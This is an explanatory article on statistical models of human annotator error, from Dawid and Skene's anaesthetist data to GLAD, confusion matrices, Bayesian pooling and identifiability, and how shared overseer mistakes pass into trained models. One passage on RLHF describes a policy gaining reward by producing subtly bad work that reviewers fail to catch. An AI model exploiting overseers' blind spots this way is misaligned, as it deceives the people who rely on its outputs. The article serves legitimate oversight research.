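# Modelling the errors of human overseers to keep them out of trained models

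## How a trained model comes to repeat its overseers' mistakes

Most machine-learning systems learn from examples that people have labelled. Someone labels a photograph "heron" or picks the better of two chatbot replies, and a training algorithm adjusts the model until its outputs match those judgments as closely as possible. The people who supply the judgments are the model's overseers, and the literature usually calls them annotators when they supply labels or comparisons. They make mistakes, sometimes because they are tired or don't know the subject, and sometimes because nearly anyone would get the question wrong.

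Statistical work that began in the 1970s tries to keep annotators' mistakes out of the trained model. It uses an error model, which gives the probability that each annotator will choose a particular answer, depending on the right answer. A computer can combine these probabilities with the annotators' actual answers to infer which answers are probably right. The trained model then learns from the inferred answers instead of the raw ones.

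This work matters because the industry uses too many labels for anyone to recheck. Ibrahim, Traganitis and colleagues (2024) report in *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* that the image collection ImageNet has about 14 million annotations from some 25,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk marketplace. Similar labour now goes into chatbots through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a reward model on human comparisons and then use its scores to train the chatbot.

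### The set-up

The items to be labelled might be photographs, essays or computer programs. Each has a true label that nobody in the system observes. Several annotators each label some of the items, since paying everyone to label everything would cost too much. The learner, which is the model in training, receives only the items and the annotators' labels.

All this assumes that a true label exists. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Ground Truth to Measurement* that in a task such as spotting offensive remarks, two annotators may each hold a stable and defensible view, in which case their disagreement is not an error. By contrast, *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK's AI Security Institute, stipulates for its own problem that an output has a quality someone could know in theory, even if a human judge can't discern it on the spot. Strictly speaking, overseer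 error arises only in tasks where such a quality exists.

For each item the learner outputs a probability for every possible label. The usual training algorithm penalises it by minus the logarithm of the probability it gave to the label the annotator chose. Take some recognisable kind of item that annotators call "good" 70% of the time. If the learner outputs a probability *q* of "good" for such items, its average penalty is

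−0.7 log *q* − 0.3 log(1 − *q*).

The penalty is lowest where 0.7/*q* equals 0.3/(1 − *q*), which is at *q* = 0.7. The same calculation works for any other percentage. So a learner with enough data, and enough capacity to tell the kinds of item apart, learns the probability that overseers will give an item each label. The true label isn't in the formula, so whether the items were in fact good or bad doesn't affect the result. A reward model likewise learns how likely overseers are to prefer one reply to another.

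### Random and systematic error

The harm this does depends on the kind of mistake. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) makes the usual distinction between random errors, which occur unpredictably across items and push the labels in no particular direction, and systematic errors, which depart from the right answer in a consistent and predictable way.

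Suppose overseers label 1,000 items as good or bad. Nine hundred are ordinary, half good and half bad, and overseers mislabel 10% of these at random. The other 100 are bad in subtle ways, such as programs with a well-hidden security hole, and overseers call 70% of them good. Overseers therefore label 810 ordinary items and 30 subtle ones correctly, which makes them 84% accurate. A learner then trains on overseer labels for a dataset with the same proportions, large enough for it to find every pattern, and predicts the label overseers are more likely to give each item. It labels all 900 ordinary items correctly, because overseers usually do, but it labels all 100 subtle items good, because overseers usually make that mistake.

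The learner is 90% accurate, better than the people who taught it, and on the subtle items it is worse than they are. Taking a majority vote, which means keeping the most frequent label for each item and counting every annotator equally, leads to the same place:

| Method | Ordinary items right (of 900) | Subtle items right (of 100) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| One overseer per item | 810 | 30 | 84% |
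| Majority of 5 overseers | 892 | 16 | 91% |
| Majority of 25 overseers | 900 | 2 | 90% |
| Learner's likelier label | 900 | 0 | 90% |

An ordinary test would not expose the problem. Suppose the developers hold back some of the overseers' labels and measure how often the learner agrees with them. It agrees on 90% of the ordinary items and 70% of the subtle ones, for an overall score of 88%. A perfect model would score 84%, because the other 16% of the labels are wrong. Developers who chose between the two by this score would pick the flawed learner.

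Real annotation errors have this kind of structure. Chew and colleagues split them into the difficulty of the item, the stable tendencies of the annotator, and momentary lapses, such as those caused by tiredness. They studied 500 pairs of sentences, where four annotators had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. Error rates varied more between items than between annotators, and the odds of a wrong label were about nine times as high on ambiguous items. The ninefold figure needs some care, because the researchers identified the ambiguous items partly from the annotations themselves. They also counted a label as wrong when it differed from the consensus, so a mistake shared by all four annotators would have counted as correct. Shared mistakes are the ones that cause the harm in the example above. Hiring more annotators dilutes each person's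 quirks but does not help with items that mislead all of them.

The example assumes that subtly bad work makes up a tenth of the items, but in RLHF that proportion can change. A second model is trained to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly, and the reward model has learned that overseers approve of good work 90% of the time, subtly bad work 70% of the time and plainly bad work 10% of the time. Where good work is hard to produce, the second model can raise its score more easily with subtly bad work. If such work came to make up half of its output, the reward model's accuracy would drop from 90% to 50%, even though the reward model itself had not changed. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), which concerns the use of AI agents for safety research, makes the general point that optimisation pressure concentrates an agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers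 are least likely to catch.

The danger grows as the model becomes more capable than its overseers. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that evaluators' biases can produce systematic errors even under scalable oversight, a set of procedures meant to help people verify the work of models more capable than themselves.

### What anyone can do about it

The simplest response is to collect more judgments and average them. The number of annotators who judge each item, called the redundancy of the data, is often low, and *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) treats three or fewer labels per item as a hard case for any method of combining them. Raising the redundancy works well against random error, as the ordinary items in the table show. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from UK AISI, explains that a procedure that consults a fallible human can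 overcome noise by sampling enough answers, but has to ask different questions where the human is systematically wrong.

Another response is to collect better answers. Trusted labels, or gold labels, are a small set of answers established by more reliable means than ordinary annotation, perhaps by running the program or paying a specialist to spend a day on it. Crowdsourcing platforms have long used them to screen workers. *A Technical Survey on Statistical Modelling and Design Methods for Crowdsourcing* (2018) describes how platforms hide control questions with known answers among the real ones and remove workers who do badly. This typically discards everything those workers did, including their correct answers, and others must redo it at further cost. Gold labels can also be wrong. Han, Adıgüzel and Carpenter (2024) remark in *Crowdsourcing with Difficulty* that the "gold standards" used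 for training are often biased and almost always noisy. UK AISI lists other ways to improve the judgments, such as giving raters more time, letting them discuss a case first, and weighting their answers by how confident they are. It leaves open whether these help with alignment.

Another option is to leave the labels as they are and rely on the learner's own generalization. OpenAI's *Weak-to-strong generalization* (2023) considers whether a strong model would imitate its weak supervisor's errors or learn what the supervisor was trying to convey. The example suggests how the second could happen. If the learner separates good items from bad ones but does not distinguish subtly bad items from plainly bad ones, it finds 550 bad items, of which overseers called 115 good, and correctly predicts "bad" for all of them. The problem arises if it does distinguish them, because it can then learn that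 overseers approve of the subtly bad ones. Greater capability could make either outcome more likely.

The remaining response is to model the errors. The basic tool is the confusion matrix, a table that gives, for each true label, the probability that a particular annotator gives each possible label. Here are two such tables side by side, for a generalist and a specialist working through a batch of items in which any bad ones are of the subtle kind:

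| True label | Generalist: "good" | Generalist: "bad" | Specialist: "good" | Specialist: "bad" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Bad | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

If two generalists call an item good and the specialist calls it bad, a majority vote labels it good. Multiplying the probabilities in the tables gives this pattern of answers a chance of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.95, or about 0.47, if the item is bad, and 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.05, or about 0.04, if it is good. If good and bad items are equally common, the odds are better than eleven to one that the item is bad.

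An error model can in principle go further and overrule a majority of equally competent people, which is its main attraction for anyone worried about systematic mistakes. If 25 overseers judged one of the 1,000 items and 18 said "good" and 7 said "bad", the split would look like that of a subtly bad item, because a good item should draw 22 or 23 votes for "good" and a subtly bad one 17 or 18. Even though good items outnumber subtly bad ones by 450 to 100, the odds would be about five to one that this item is bad. No averaging of the votes could reach that verdict, since the 25 overseers are all alike and most of them said "good".

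This depends on having the right probabilities, though. Someone must know that the subtle kind exists and that overseers approve of it 70% of the time. With plenty of trusted labels, one could find that rate by counting. The field's founding idea is that one can sometimes work out the probabilities without trusted labels.

### Dawid and Skene's patients

The idea comes from medicine. Patient records contain errors of measurement, and Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each observer's error rates even when the patient's "true" response is unavailable. *Statistical Models for Repeated Categorical Ratings* (Pullin, Gurrin and Vukcevic, 2023) describes the original data. Five anaesthetists read standard forms on 45 patients and rated each patient's health before an operation on a four-point scale; one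 of them read the forms three times, several weeks apart. With no true ratings to compare with, Dawid and Skene's algorithm alternates between estimating the true ratings from the anaesthetists' error rates and estimating the error rates from the true ratings, until both sets of estimates stabilise. Roughly speaking, it rates an anaesthetist as less reliable if they often depart from what the others agree on.

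When Pullin and colleagues refitted the model with modern software, they estimated that all five anaesthetists were fairly accurate and that their most common mistake was to be one point off. The model left almost no doubt about the true rating for 40 of the 45 patients, but that confidence depends on the model's assumptions, since there was still no independent answer to check it against. The approach had reached machine learning by the 1990s. In *Inferring Ground Truth from Subjective Labelling of Venus Images*, Smyth, Fayyad and colleagues (1994) used it to estimate how far to trust experts who were marking small volcanoes on radar images of Venus, where nobody could check the labels on site.

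The most important assumption is conditional independence, which means that once the true label is known, one annotator's answer doesn't help predict another's. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019) call it debatable in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, but note that the model has proved very useful in practice. An early reason for doubt came from *Assessment of fitness for surgical procedures and the variability of anaesthetists' judgments* (Wilson, Williams and colleagues, 1980), a follow-up that Skene co-authored. It had ten anaesthetists judge 200 patients and found clusters of anaesthetists who agreed well with one another. Either shared accuracy or shared habits could have produced these clusters.

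The 1,000 items violate the assumption of conditional independence. An overseer calls a bad item good about 21% of the time. If a colleague has already called the item good, the figure rises to 47%, because the item is then much more likely to be one of the subtle ones. A model that assumes conditional independence treats the second "good" as new evidence, even though the two overseers are often making the same mistake.

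## Choosing and fitting a model of annotator error

Besides deciding whether to assume conditional independence, whoever builds an error model must decide how much annotators may differ from one another, whether their mistakes depend on the true label, and whether some items are harder than others. Allowing for each of these adds parameters that must be estimated from the same votes. The model needs enough parameters to describe the mistakes people make, but not so many that it fits noise in the data.

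### One accuracy for each annotator

The simplest useful model gives annotator *j* a single accuracy, *p<sub>j</sub>*. With *K* possible labels, the annotator picks the right one with probability *p<sub>j</sub>* and each wrong one with probability (1 − *p<sub>j</sub>*)/(*K* − 1). This is called the one-coin model because it treats whether the annotator is right as the flip of a single biased coin.

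This is already enough for one good annotator to outvote two poor ones. Suppose A has an accuracy of 0.9, B and C have 0.6, and good and bad items are equally common. A calls an item bad, but B and C call it good. These votes have a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144 if the item is bad and 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036 if it is good. The odds are therefore four to one in favour of A's answer, a probability of 0.8. Taken one at a time, A's vote multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.1 = 9 and each opposing vote multiplies them by 0.4/0.6 = 2/3, which again gives 9 × (2/3)² = 4. It would take six annotators like B to outvote A. An annotator with an accuracy of 0.5 has no influence, and a vote from one below 0.5 counts in favour of the opposite answer.

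Ibrahim and colleagues describe an even cruder version, the spammer-hammer model, in which every annotator either always answers correctly or answers at random.

A single accuracy leaves out the direction of an annotator's mistakes. The generalist in the earlier example passed 90% of good items but caught only 30% of subtly bad ones. With equal numbers of each, that averages to an accuracy of 0.6, the same as B's. The one-coin model would then give the generalist's "good" and "bad" the same modest weight, although "bad" is much stronger evidence. The generalist says "bad" three times as often about bad items as about good ones (0.3 against 0.1), so that answer triples the odds that the item is bad. The answer "good" raises the odds that the item is good by a factor of only 0.9/0.7, or about 1.3.

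### A confusion matrix for each annotator

The Dawid-Skene model keeps this information by giving each annotator a full confusion matrix, whose entry θ<sub>*j*</sub>(*k*, *l*) is the probability that annotator *j* answers *l* when the true label is *k*. Each row adds up to 1, so with *K* possible labels an annotator has *K*(*K* − 1) free parameters, which is two for a yes-or-no question and 20 for a five-point scale. The confusion-vector model, an intermediate option, gives each annotator one accuracy for each true label and spreads the wrong answers evenly, so it needs only *K* parameters per annotator.

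A full matrix can describe an annotator who is too lenient, one who mixes up neighbouring grades, or one who has misread the instructions and answers everything backwards. Liu and Wang (2012), in *TrueLabel + Confusions*, worked with trained judges who graded web pages for a search engine on a five-point scale. They wanted the matrices to show which grades each judge confused, so that the company could plan tutoring and revise its guidelines.

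Using a single matrix requires a strong assumption about items. In *Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing*, Traganitis and Giannakis (2021) state the assumption that annotators behave in a constant way and that an item influences their answer only through its true label. The model therefore treats all bad items alike. For the 1,000 items in the earlier example, a single matrix can represent only the average rate at which overseers pass bad work, about 21%, which is wrong for both plainly bad and subtly bad items.

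### Harder items and different ways of seeing them

The obvious repair is to give each item a number too. Whitehill, Ruvolo and colleagues (2009), in *Whose Vote Should Count More*, did so in a model called GLAD, short for "generative model of labels, abilities, and difficulties". For a yes-or-no question, the probability that annotator *j* labels item *i* correctly is

1 / (1 + exp(−*a<sub>j</sub>e<sub>i</sub>*)),

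where *a<sub>j</sub>* is the annotator's ability and *e<sub>i</sub>*, always positive, is how easy the item is. An annotator with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time on an item with an easiness of 1, and 55% of the time when the easiness is 0.1. A negative ability describes someone who tends to give the opposite of the right answer. The model needs one number per annotator and one per item.

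A simulation in the same paper shows how much the extra parameters can help. Fifty simulated annotators labelled 1,000 images, half of which were easy enough that everyone labelled them correctly. On the hard half, good annotators were right 95% of the time and bad ones 54%. The majority vote got 11.2% of the labels wrong, Dawid-Skene 8.4% and GLAD 4.5%. The paper gives the ratio of good to bad annotators as 25 to 1, but a majority vote with 48 good annotators would almost never be wrong, so the ratio must be reversed, with two good annotators and 48 bad. Dawid-Skene does worse than GLAD because it averages each annotator's accuracy over easy and hard images. On average, good annotators are right 97.5% of the time and bad ones 77%, so Dawid-Skene gives a good annotator's vote about three times the weight of a bad one's. On the hard images, which are the only ones annotators disagree about,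 it should have about 18 times the weight.

GLAD cannot describe an item that competent people usually get wrong, and this matters a great deal for oversight. In the model, an annotator with positive ability is right at least half the time, however hard the item, because difficulty only pulls the probability of a correct label down towards 50%. If 70% of competent overseers call a subtly bad program good, GLAD can at best treat it as a good program that is somewhat hard to judge.

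Welinder, Branson and colleagues (2010), in *The Multidimensional Wisdom of Crowds*, removed that limit. In their model each image is a point *x<sub>i</sub>* in a space of one or more dimensions, which might stand for features such as beak shape or neck length. An annotator sees the point with some random noise of size σ<sub>*j*</sub>, weighs the features in a personal direction *w<sub>j</sub>*, and answers "yes" if the result is above a personal threshold τ<sub>*j*</sub>. The probability of a "yes" is

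Φ((*w<sub>j</sub>* · *x<sub>i</sub>* − τ<sub>*j*</sub>) / σ<sub>*j*</sub>),

where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which rises from 0 to 1 and passes ½ at zero. Only the ratios of *w* and τ to σ matter, so in *D* dimensions the model has *D* + 1 numbers per annotator and *D* per item.

Competence and bias are now separate. Suppose true positives lie above zero on a single dimension. An annotator with a threshold of 1 and noise of 0.5 says "yes" to a true positive at 0.4 with probability Φ(−1.2), or about 12%. Halving the noise makes the annotator more careful, but it lowers that probability to less than 1%. A careful annotator with the wrong standard therefore makes the same mistake almost every time, so the error is systematic.

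To see whether real annotators differ in this way, Welinder and colleagues asked 40 people per picture whether each of 240 pictures contained a duck. The pictures showed two kinds of duck, Canada geese, red-necked grebes, or no clearly visible bird. The model, fitted only to the yes-or-no answers, revealed roughly three groups of annotators: those who separated ducks from everything else, those who also counted grebes as ducks, and those who counted both grebes and geese. The inferred labels were right for 75.4% of the images, against 68.3% for the majority vote and 60.4% for GLAD. In simulations by the same group, GLAD also did worse than the majority vote when annotators' thresholds varied widely, which helps to explain its low accuracy here. The model's success with ducks depended on the people who could tell a grebe from a duck, because the votes would have contained no information about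 the difference if everyone had confused the two.

A still more flexible model gives every item its own confusion matrix, added to the annotator's. Ibrahim and colleagues review a model of this type. It can represent an item that misleads everybody, but a handful of votes on one item is very little data for estimating a whole matrix.

### Comparisons between two replies

RLHF uses comparisons, so the error model has to describe a choice between two replies. The standard one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each reply a hidden reward *r* and makes the probability of a choice depend on the difference. As Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, point out, it treats all annotators as alike. Several research groups have therefore added a number β<sub>*j*</sub> for each annotator's consistency, usually under the name "rationality". Annotator *j* prefers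 reply 1 to reply 2 with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−β<sub>*j*</sub>(*r*<sub>1</sub> − *r*<sub>2</sub>))).

If reply 1 is better by one unit of reward, an annotator with a β of 3 chooses it 95% of the time and one with a β of 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. An annotator with a β of zero chooses at random, so their comparisons have no effect on the estimated rewards. Doubling every β and halving every reward would leave the probabilities unchanged, so the modeller has to fix the scale, for instance by making the average β equal to 1.

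The formula is GLAD's with the difference in reward in place of the item's easiness. β can separate careful annotators from careless ones but, as in GLAD, it can't show that the careful ones share a bias. The model assumes that anyone with a positive β prefers the better reply more than half the time. If most annotators prefer a confident wrong answer to a hesitant right one, the fit will give the confident answer the higher reward and record the people who chose the right answer as inconsistent.

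Liu and colleagues also criticise using a single β for all contexts, because the same person may be reliable on some prompts and much less reliable on others. They describe extensions in which β varies with the type of prompt or the annotator's background, and others in which each annotator or group has its own rewards. Fitting separate rewards cannot determine whose rewards the trained model should follow.

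### Fitting the Dawid-Skene model

None of these numbers is known in advance. Dawid and Skene's approach is to look for the values that make the observed votes most probable. Write π<sub>*k*</sub> for the share of items whose true label is *k*, and *v<sub>ij</sub>* for annotator *j*'s vote on item *i*. The probability of all the votes on item *i* is

Σ<sub>*k*</sub> π<sub>*k*</sub> Π<sub>*j*</sub> θ<sub>*j*</sub>(*k*, *v<sub>ij</sub>*),

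where the product runs over the annotators who labelled that item. Conditional independence is what permits the multiplication. The likelihood of the whole dataset is the product of these sums over all items.

Maximising it directly is awkward, because the true label is hidden inside each sum. The alternation that Dawid and Skene used on the anaesthetists' ratings, known as expectation-maximization (EM), gets round this:

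1. Give each item its majority label, as a provisional answer.
2. Estimate each annotator's matrix and the class frequencies by counting against the provisional answers.
3. For each item, compute the probability of each true label, which is π<sub>*k*</sub> Π<sub>*j*</sub> θ<sub>*j*</sub>(*k*, *v<sub>ij</sub>*) divided by the sum of that expression over all labels.
4. Return to step 2 with these probabilities as the provisional answers, and repeat until the numbers stop changing.

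The table below shows the procedure applied to 200 items, each labelled good or bad by three annotators. The counts are the averages expected from annotators with accuracies of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7, so the correct result is known.

| Votes | Majority says "good" | Majority says "bad" | Probability that the majority is right, first pass | Final probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 45 items | 45 items | 0.99 | 0.98 |
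| A and B against C | 21 items | 21 items | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| A and C against B | 21 items | 21 items | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| B and C against A | 13 items | 13 items | 0.68 | 0.38 |

The majority vote labels 100 items good and 100 bad. A agrees with it on 87 items of each kind, and B and C on 79 each. So in the first set of matrices A has 0.87 on the diagonal and 0.13 off it, and B and C have 0.79 and 0.21. (In real data the two rows of a matrix would normally differ.) Now take an item that B and C call good and A calls bad. The probability that it is good and gets these votes is 0.5 × 0.13 × 0.79 × 0.79, or about 0.041. The probability that it is bad and gets them is 0.5 × 0.87 × 0.21 × 0.21, or about 0.019. Dividing the first number by the sum of the two gives a probability of 0.68 that the item is good.

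When the algorithm returns to step 2, that item counts as 0.68 of a good item and 0.32 of a bad one. Adding up these fractions over all items lowers A's estimated accuracy from 0.87 to 0.85 and B's and C's from 0.79 to 0.74. B and C lose more because some of their apparent accuracy came from outvoting A. With the new matrices, the probability that B and C are right against A falls to 0.59. That probability drops below one half on the seventh pass, and after several dozen passes the accuracies settle at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.7. The algorithm then chooses A's label on all 26 disputed items, though with a probability of only 0.62.

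The votes already contained the information that singles out A. A agrees with B on 132 of the 200 items and with C on 132, whereas B and C agree on only 116. If annotators make their mistakes independently, the one who agrees most with the others must be the most accurate. If B and C had tended to make the same mistakes, they would have agreed more often and would have looked more accurate by the same calculation.

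### How a fit goes wrong

Each pass of EM raises the likelihood or leaves it unchanged, but the algorithm can still stop at a local maximum that is not the highest. Different starting points then lead to different answers with different likelihoods. The usual precaution is to run EM many times from random starts, as well as from the majority vote, and keep the run with the highest likelihood. The starting point does not always matter much. When Whitehill and colleagues ran GLAD from 50 random starts on simulated data, the accuracy of the inferred labels had a standard deviation of only 0.024 percentage points. But *Truth Inference at Scale* reports that its own algorithm sometimes missed the best solution when it started from the majority vote.

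The rates at which annotators agree can provide a better starting point. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2014), in *Spectral Methods meet EM*, give a short formula for the one-coin model. With two labels, subtracting one half from the rate at which two annotators agree, then halving the result, gives the product of the amounts by which their accuracies exceed one half. In the table above, this product is 0.08 for A and B, 0.08 for A and C, and 0.04 for B and C. A's accuracy therefore exceeds one half by √(0.08 × 0.08 / 0.04) = 0.4, which gives 0.9 without any passes of EM.

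Estimating full confusion matrices requires comparing more than two annotators at a time. Zhang and colleagues split the annotators into three groups, average the votes within each group, and tabulate how often each combination of labels occurs across the three. Tensor decomposition then breaks this three-way table into one component per true label, and these components give rough confusion matrices from which to start EM. They proved that a single pass of EM from this start gives estimates about as accurate as any method could achieve, provided that there are enough annotators and items and the Dawid-Skene assumptions hold.

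In practice, starting from the majority vote worked nearly as well as a spectral start. On five real datasets, the error rates from the two starts differed by at most about one percentage point, and the majority-vote start did slightly better on two of the datasets. The largest gap came from a set of 108 bird pictures, where it amounts to roughly one picture. A spectral start is still useful as a check, because if the two starts lead to very different solutions, something is wrong with the data or the model.

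Fitting can also fail by swapping the names of the classes. The likelihood stays exactly the same if "good" and "bad" are exchanged among the true labels and the rows of every matrix are swapped to match. In the formula above, for example, the square root could equally be −0.4, which would make A right 10% of the time. A swap that affects everyone is easy to spot because all the matrices have their large entries off the diagonal, and starting from the majority vote usually avoids it. Zhang and colleagues match each component to the label with the largest entry, assuming that each group of annotators, on average, gives the right label more often than any particular wrong one. The name "good" is attached to good items only because of this assumption, so a crowd that was wrong more often than right would produce equally tidy matrices with the names reversed.

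The most common trouble is a shortage of labels. One dataset in *Truth Inference at Scale* consists of 300 tweets about the weather that 461 workers sorted into five categories of sentiment. They supplied 1,720 labels in total, fewer than four each. Here is how many numbers various models would have to estimate from them, leaving aside the class frequencies:

| Model | Numbers for *J* annotators, *N* items and *K* labels | For the 461 workers |
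|---|---|---|
| One matrix shared by everyone | *K*(*K* − 1) | 20 |
| One accuracy per annotator | *J* | 461 |
| Ability and easiness (GLAD) | *J* + *N* | 761 |
| One accuracy per annotator and true label | *JK* | 2,305 |
| One matrix per annotator (Dawid-Skene) | *JK*(*K* − 1) | 9,220 |

The full Dawid-Skene model has more than five unknowns for every label, so its estimated matrices fill up with zeros and ones. Suppose a worker has seen two bad items and called both of them bad. The estimated probability that this worker calls a bad item good is zero, so the next time the worker says "good", even carelessly, the algorithm treats the item as certainly good and can overrule twenty other workers who called it bad. Zhang and colleagues kept the entries of their starting matrices above a tiny positive floor, but the results of the first pass were sensitive to the size of that floor.

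Liu and Wang showed the effect of scarce data in a simulation with three judges and three grades. With 2,000 or 3,000 items, Dawid-Skene recovered the true labels best, as expected, since the data came from that model. With fewer items, its performance deteriorated quickly. Forcing all the judges to share one matrix did not solve this, because the judges differed, and the shared-matrix model estimated the class frequencies poorly even with 3,000 items.

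### Priors and pooling

When labels are scarce, the remedy is to start with a reasonable guess about each annotator and revise it using the data. *Bayesian Classifier Combination* (Ghahramani and Kim, 2003) set out a general Bayesian framework for combining imperfect classifiers, and a conference paper of the same name (Kim and Ghahramani, 2012) presented the version now known as BCC. BCC is the Dawid-Skene model with a Dirichlet prior distribution on the class frequencies and on each row of each annotator's confusion matrix.

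A Dirichlet prior works like imaginary labels added to the real ones. In the version that Liu and Wang used, a question with two possible answers, such as good or bad, would start each annotator with five imaginary items of each class, four of them labelled correctly. If an annotator then labels two bad items and gets both right, their estimated accuracy on bad items is (4 + 2)/(5 + 2), or 0.86, instead of 1. After 200 bad items, all labelled correctly, the estimate is 0.995, and the prior hardly matters. The imaginary labels can also reflect what the modeller knows about the task, for example that people confuse neighbouring grades more often than distant ones.

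With this prior, Liu and Wang's model kept its accuracy above 90% in the simulation even with very few items. They also tested it on 6,008 real ratings of 48 search results by 148 judges, comparing the inferred grades with those of a specially qualified "super-judge". As they reduced the number of ratings per item, plain Dawid-Skene lost the most accuracy. Their model slightly but consistently beat the majority vote with 30 or more ratings per item, which is far more than most projects can afford.

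The strength of the prior does not seem to need fine tuning. In *Truth Inference at Scale*, which uses a one-number model with the same kind of imaginary record, average accuracy over 19 datasets rose steeply as the prior grew to about ten imaginary items per worker, then stayed nearly flat. Setting the assumed error rate is harder. One natural method measures how far workers depart from the average vote on each item, but its estimate was too low because each worker's own vote is part of that average.

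A prior also changes the computation. BCC is meant to average over all plausible matrices, but there is no exact formula for this average. Kim and Ghahramani used Gibbs sampling, which draws many random sets of labels and matrices in proportion to their probability. *Dynamic Bayesian Combination of Multiple Imperfect Classifiers* (2012) replaced the sampling with variational Bayes, an approximation that alternates between steps much like EM. It also handles annotators who skip items naturally.

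Community-based BCC, or CBCC, learns the guess from the crowd. *Truth Inference at Scale* describes it as a model with a fixed number of groups whose members have similar matrices. A group might consist of careful workers, lenient ones, or those who click at random. The model can then use the labels of everyone else in a group to help estimate the matrix of a member who gave only four labels. If the 461 workers fell into three groups and the members of each shared one matrix exactly, the model would have 60 numbers for the matrices instead of 9,220, plus each worker's group membership.

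Priors and pooling protect the fit against chance patterns in small samples by assuming that annotators are mostly right or that they resemble one another. Neither assumption helps when most overseers make the same mistake, and a prior that favours competence makes the model more likely to label their shared answer as correct.

### Which model to use

The best guide to choosing a model is the number of labels that each annotator has given in each class. Zhang and colleagues proved that the squared error of an estimated row of a confusion matrix is inversely proportional to that number, and that no method can do better in general. Even when the true labels are known, an accuracy of 0.8 estimated from ten items has a standard error of about 0.13, which falls to 0.04 with 100 items. A sensible rule is to fit a separate matrix for each annotator when most annotators have at least a few dozen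 labels in every class that matters, and otherwise to fit a single accuracy for each annotator or pool annotators into groups, using a prior in every case.

There should also be a reason to expect lopsided mistakes before using a confusion matrix. In *Truth Inference at Scale*, models with confusion matrices did well on three datasets where workers treated the classes very differently: facial expressions, ducks, and the relevance of documents. They did less well where labels were scarce or one class was rare. For example, in the sentiment data from which the weather tweets came, the 20 numbers needed for each worker were hard to estimate even with about 290 labels per worker.

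Modelling item difficulty requires many votes per item, because the model has to estimate each item's easiness from the votes on that item. It also takes more computing time. GLAD has no simple counting step, so each pass requires a numerical search. On the largest dataset in *Truth Inference at Scale*, with 569,000 labels, GLAD took more than three hours, while majority vote took 3.5 seconds. A model with several dimensions needs even more votes, and is worth trying when there is reason to think that annotators fall into camps, as the duck-spotters did.

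Developers can test whichever model they choose by hiding some of the votes, fitting the model to the rest and checking how well it predicts the hidden ones. If a richer model predicts them worse than a simpler one, it has overfitted. A good score shows only that the model describes the overseers' behaviour, not that it finds the right answers. It is also useful to read a sample of the items on which the fitted model overrules the majority. If someone can establish the true label of such an item, GLAD and similar models can use it. Whitehill and colleagues fix the label through the prior, which improves the estimates for every annotator who voted on the item.

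## What the labels alone can and cannot settle

An error model can predict overseers' votes perfectly and still be wrong about the true labels, because different combinations of true labels and error rates can produce the same votes. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it uniquely. Allman, Matias and Rhodes (2009) explain in *Identifiability of parameters in latent structure models with many observed variables* that the question is whether the parameters could be recovered from exact knowledge of how often each pattern of votes occurs. If they couldn't, neither more data of the same kind nor a better algorithm will help.

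### Counting equations and unknowns

Suppose annotators A and B each label a long list of items good or bad. Their answers come in four combinations, whose frequencies add up to 1, so only three of the frequencies are independent. The Dawid-Skene model has five unknowns, namely the share of good items and two error rates for each annotator. A third annotator, C, adds two more unknowns but doubles the combinations to eight, which gives seven independent frequencies for seven unknowns.

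| Annotators | Possible labels | Independent frequencies | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| 2 | 5 | 24 | 44 |
| 3 | 5 | 124 | 64 |

If good and bad items are equally common and each annotator is equally accurate on both, the earlier formula for the one-coin model solves the three-annotator case. If "good" is coded as +1 and "bad" as −1, the product of an annotator's answer and the true label is +1 when the answer is right and −1 when it is wrong. For an annotator with accuracy *p*, this product averages *c* = 2*p* − 1. If A and B err independently, the product of their answers averages *c*<sub>A</sub>*c*<sub>B</sub>, because the true label's square is always 1 and so drops out.

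Let A, B and C have accuracies of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, so that their values of *c* are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4. The average products are then 0.48 for A and B, 0.32 for A and C, and 0.24 for B and C. Someone who knows only these three averages can calculate

*c*<sub>A</sub> = √(0.48 × 0.32 / 0.24) = 0.8,

which gives A an accuracy of 0.9. Dividing 0.48 and 0.32 by 0.8 then gives the values for B and C.

Without C, only the 0.48 is left. It fits accuracies of 0.9 and 0.8, but 0.98 and 0.75 fit equally well, since 0.96 × 0.5 is also 0.48. A could even be perfect and B right 74% of the time, or the other way round. In every case the two annotators agree on 74% of the items, so collecting more labels from them would not help distinguish these cases.

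When annotators may be lenient or strict and the share of good items is unknown, all seven numbers are needed: the three average answers, the three average products of pairs of answers, and the average product of all three answers. The last shows how common good items are.

Two annotators' labels are not enough to identify their error rates, even if the annotators are assumed to be interchangeable. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2022) give a counterexample in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*. In one version, 70% of items are positive and annotators mislabel 20% of each class. In the other, 80% are positive, and annotators mislabel 24.2% of the positives and 7% of the negatives. Two annotators would both say "positive" about 46% of the time in either version. Adding a third annotator makes the versions distinguishable, because all three would say "positive" 36.1% of the time in the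 first and 34.8% in the second.

The formula also fails if the third annotator, C, guesses at random, because both products involving C are then zero and the formula becomes 0/0. If C is right 51% of the time, the formula works in principle, but the two products are only 0.016 and 0.012. Measuring the smaller one with a standard error of a tenth of its value would take about 700,000 items.

### More labels, and more kinds of item than labels

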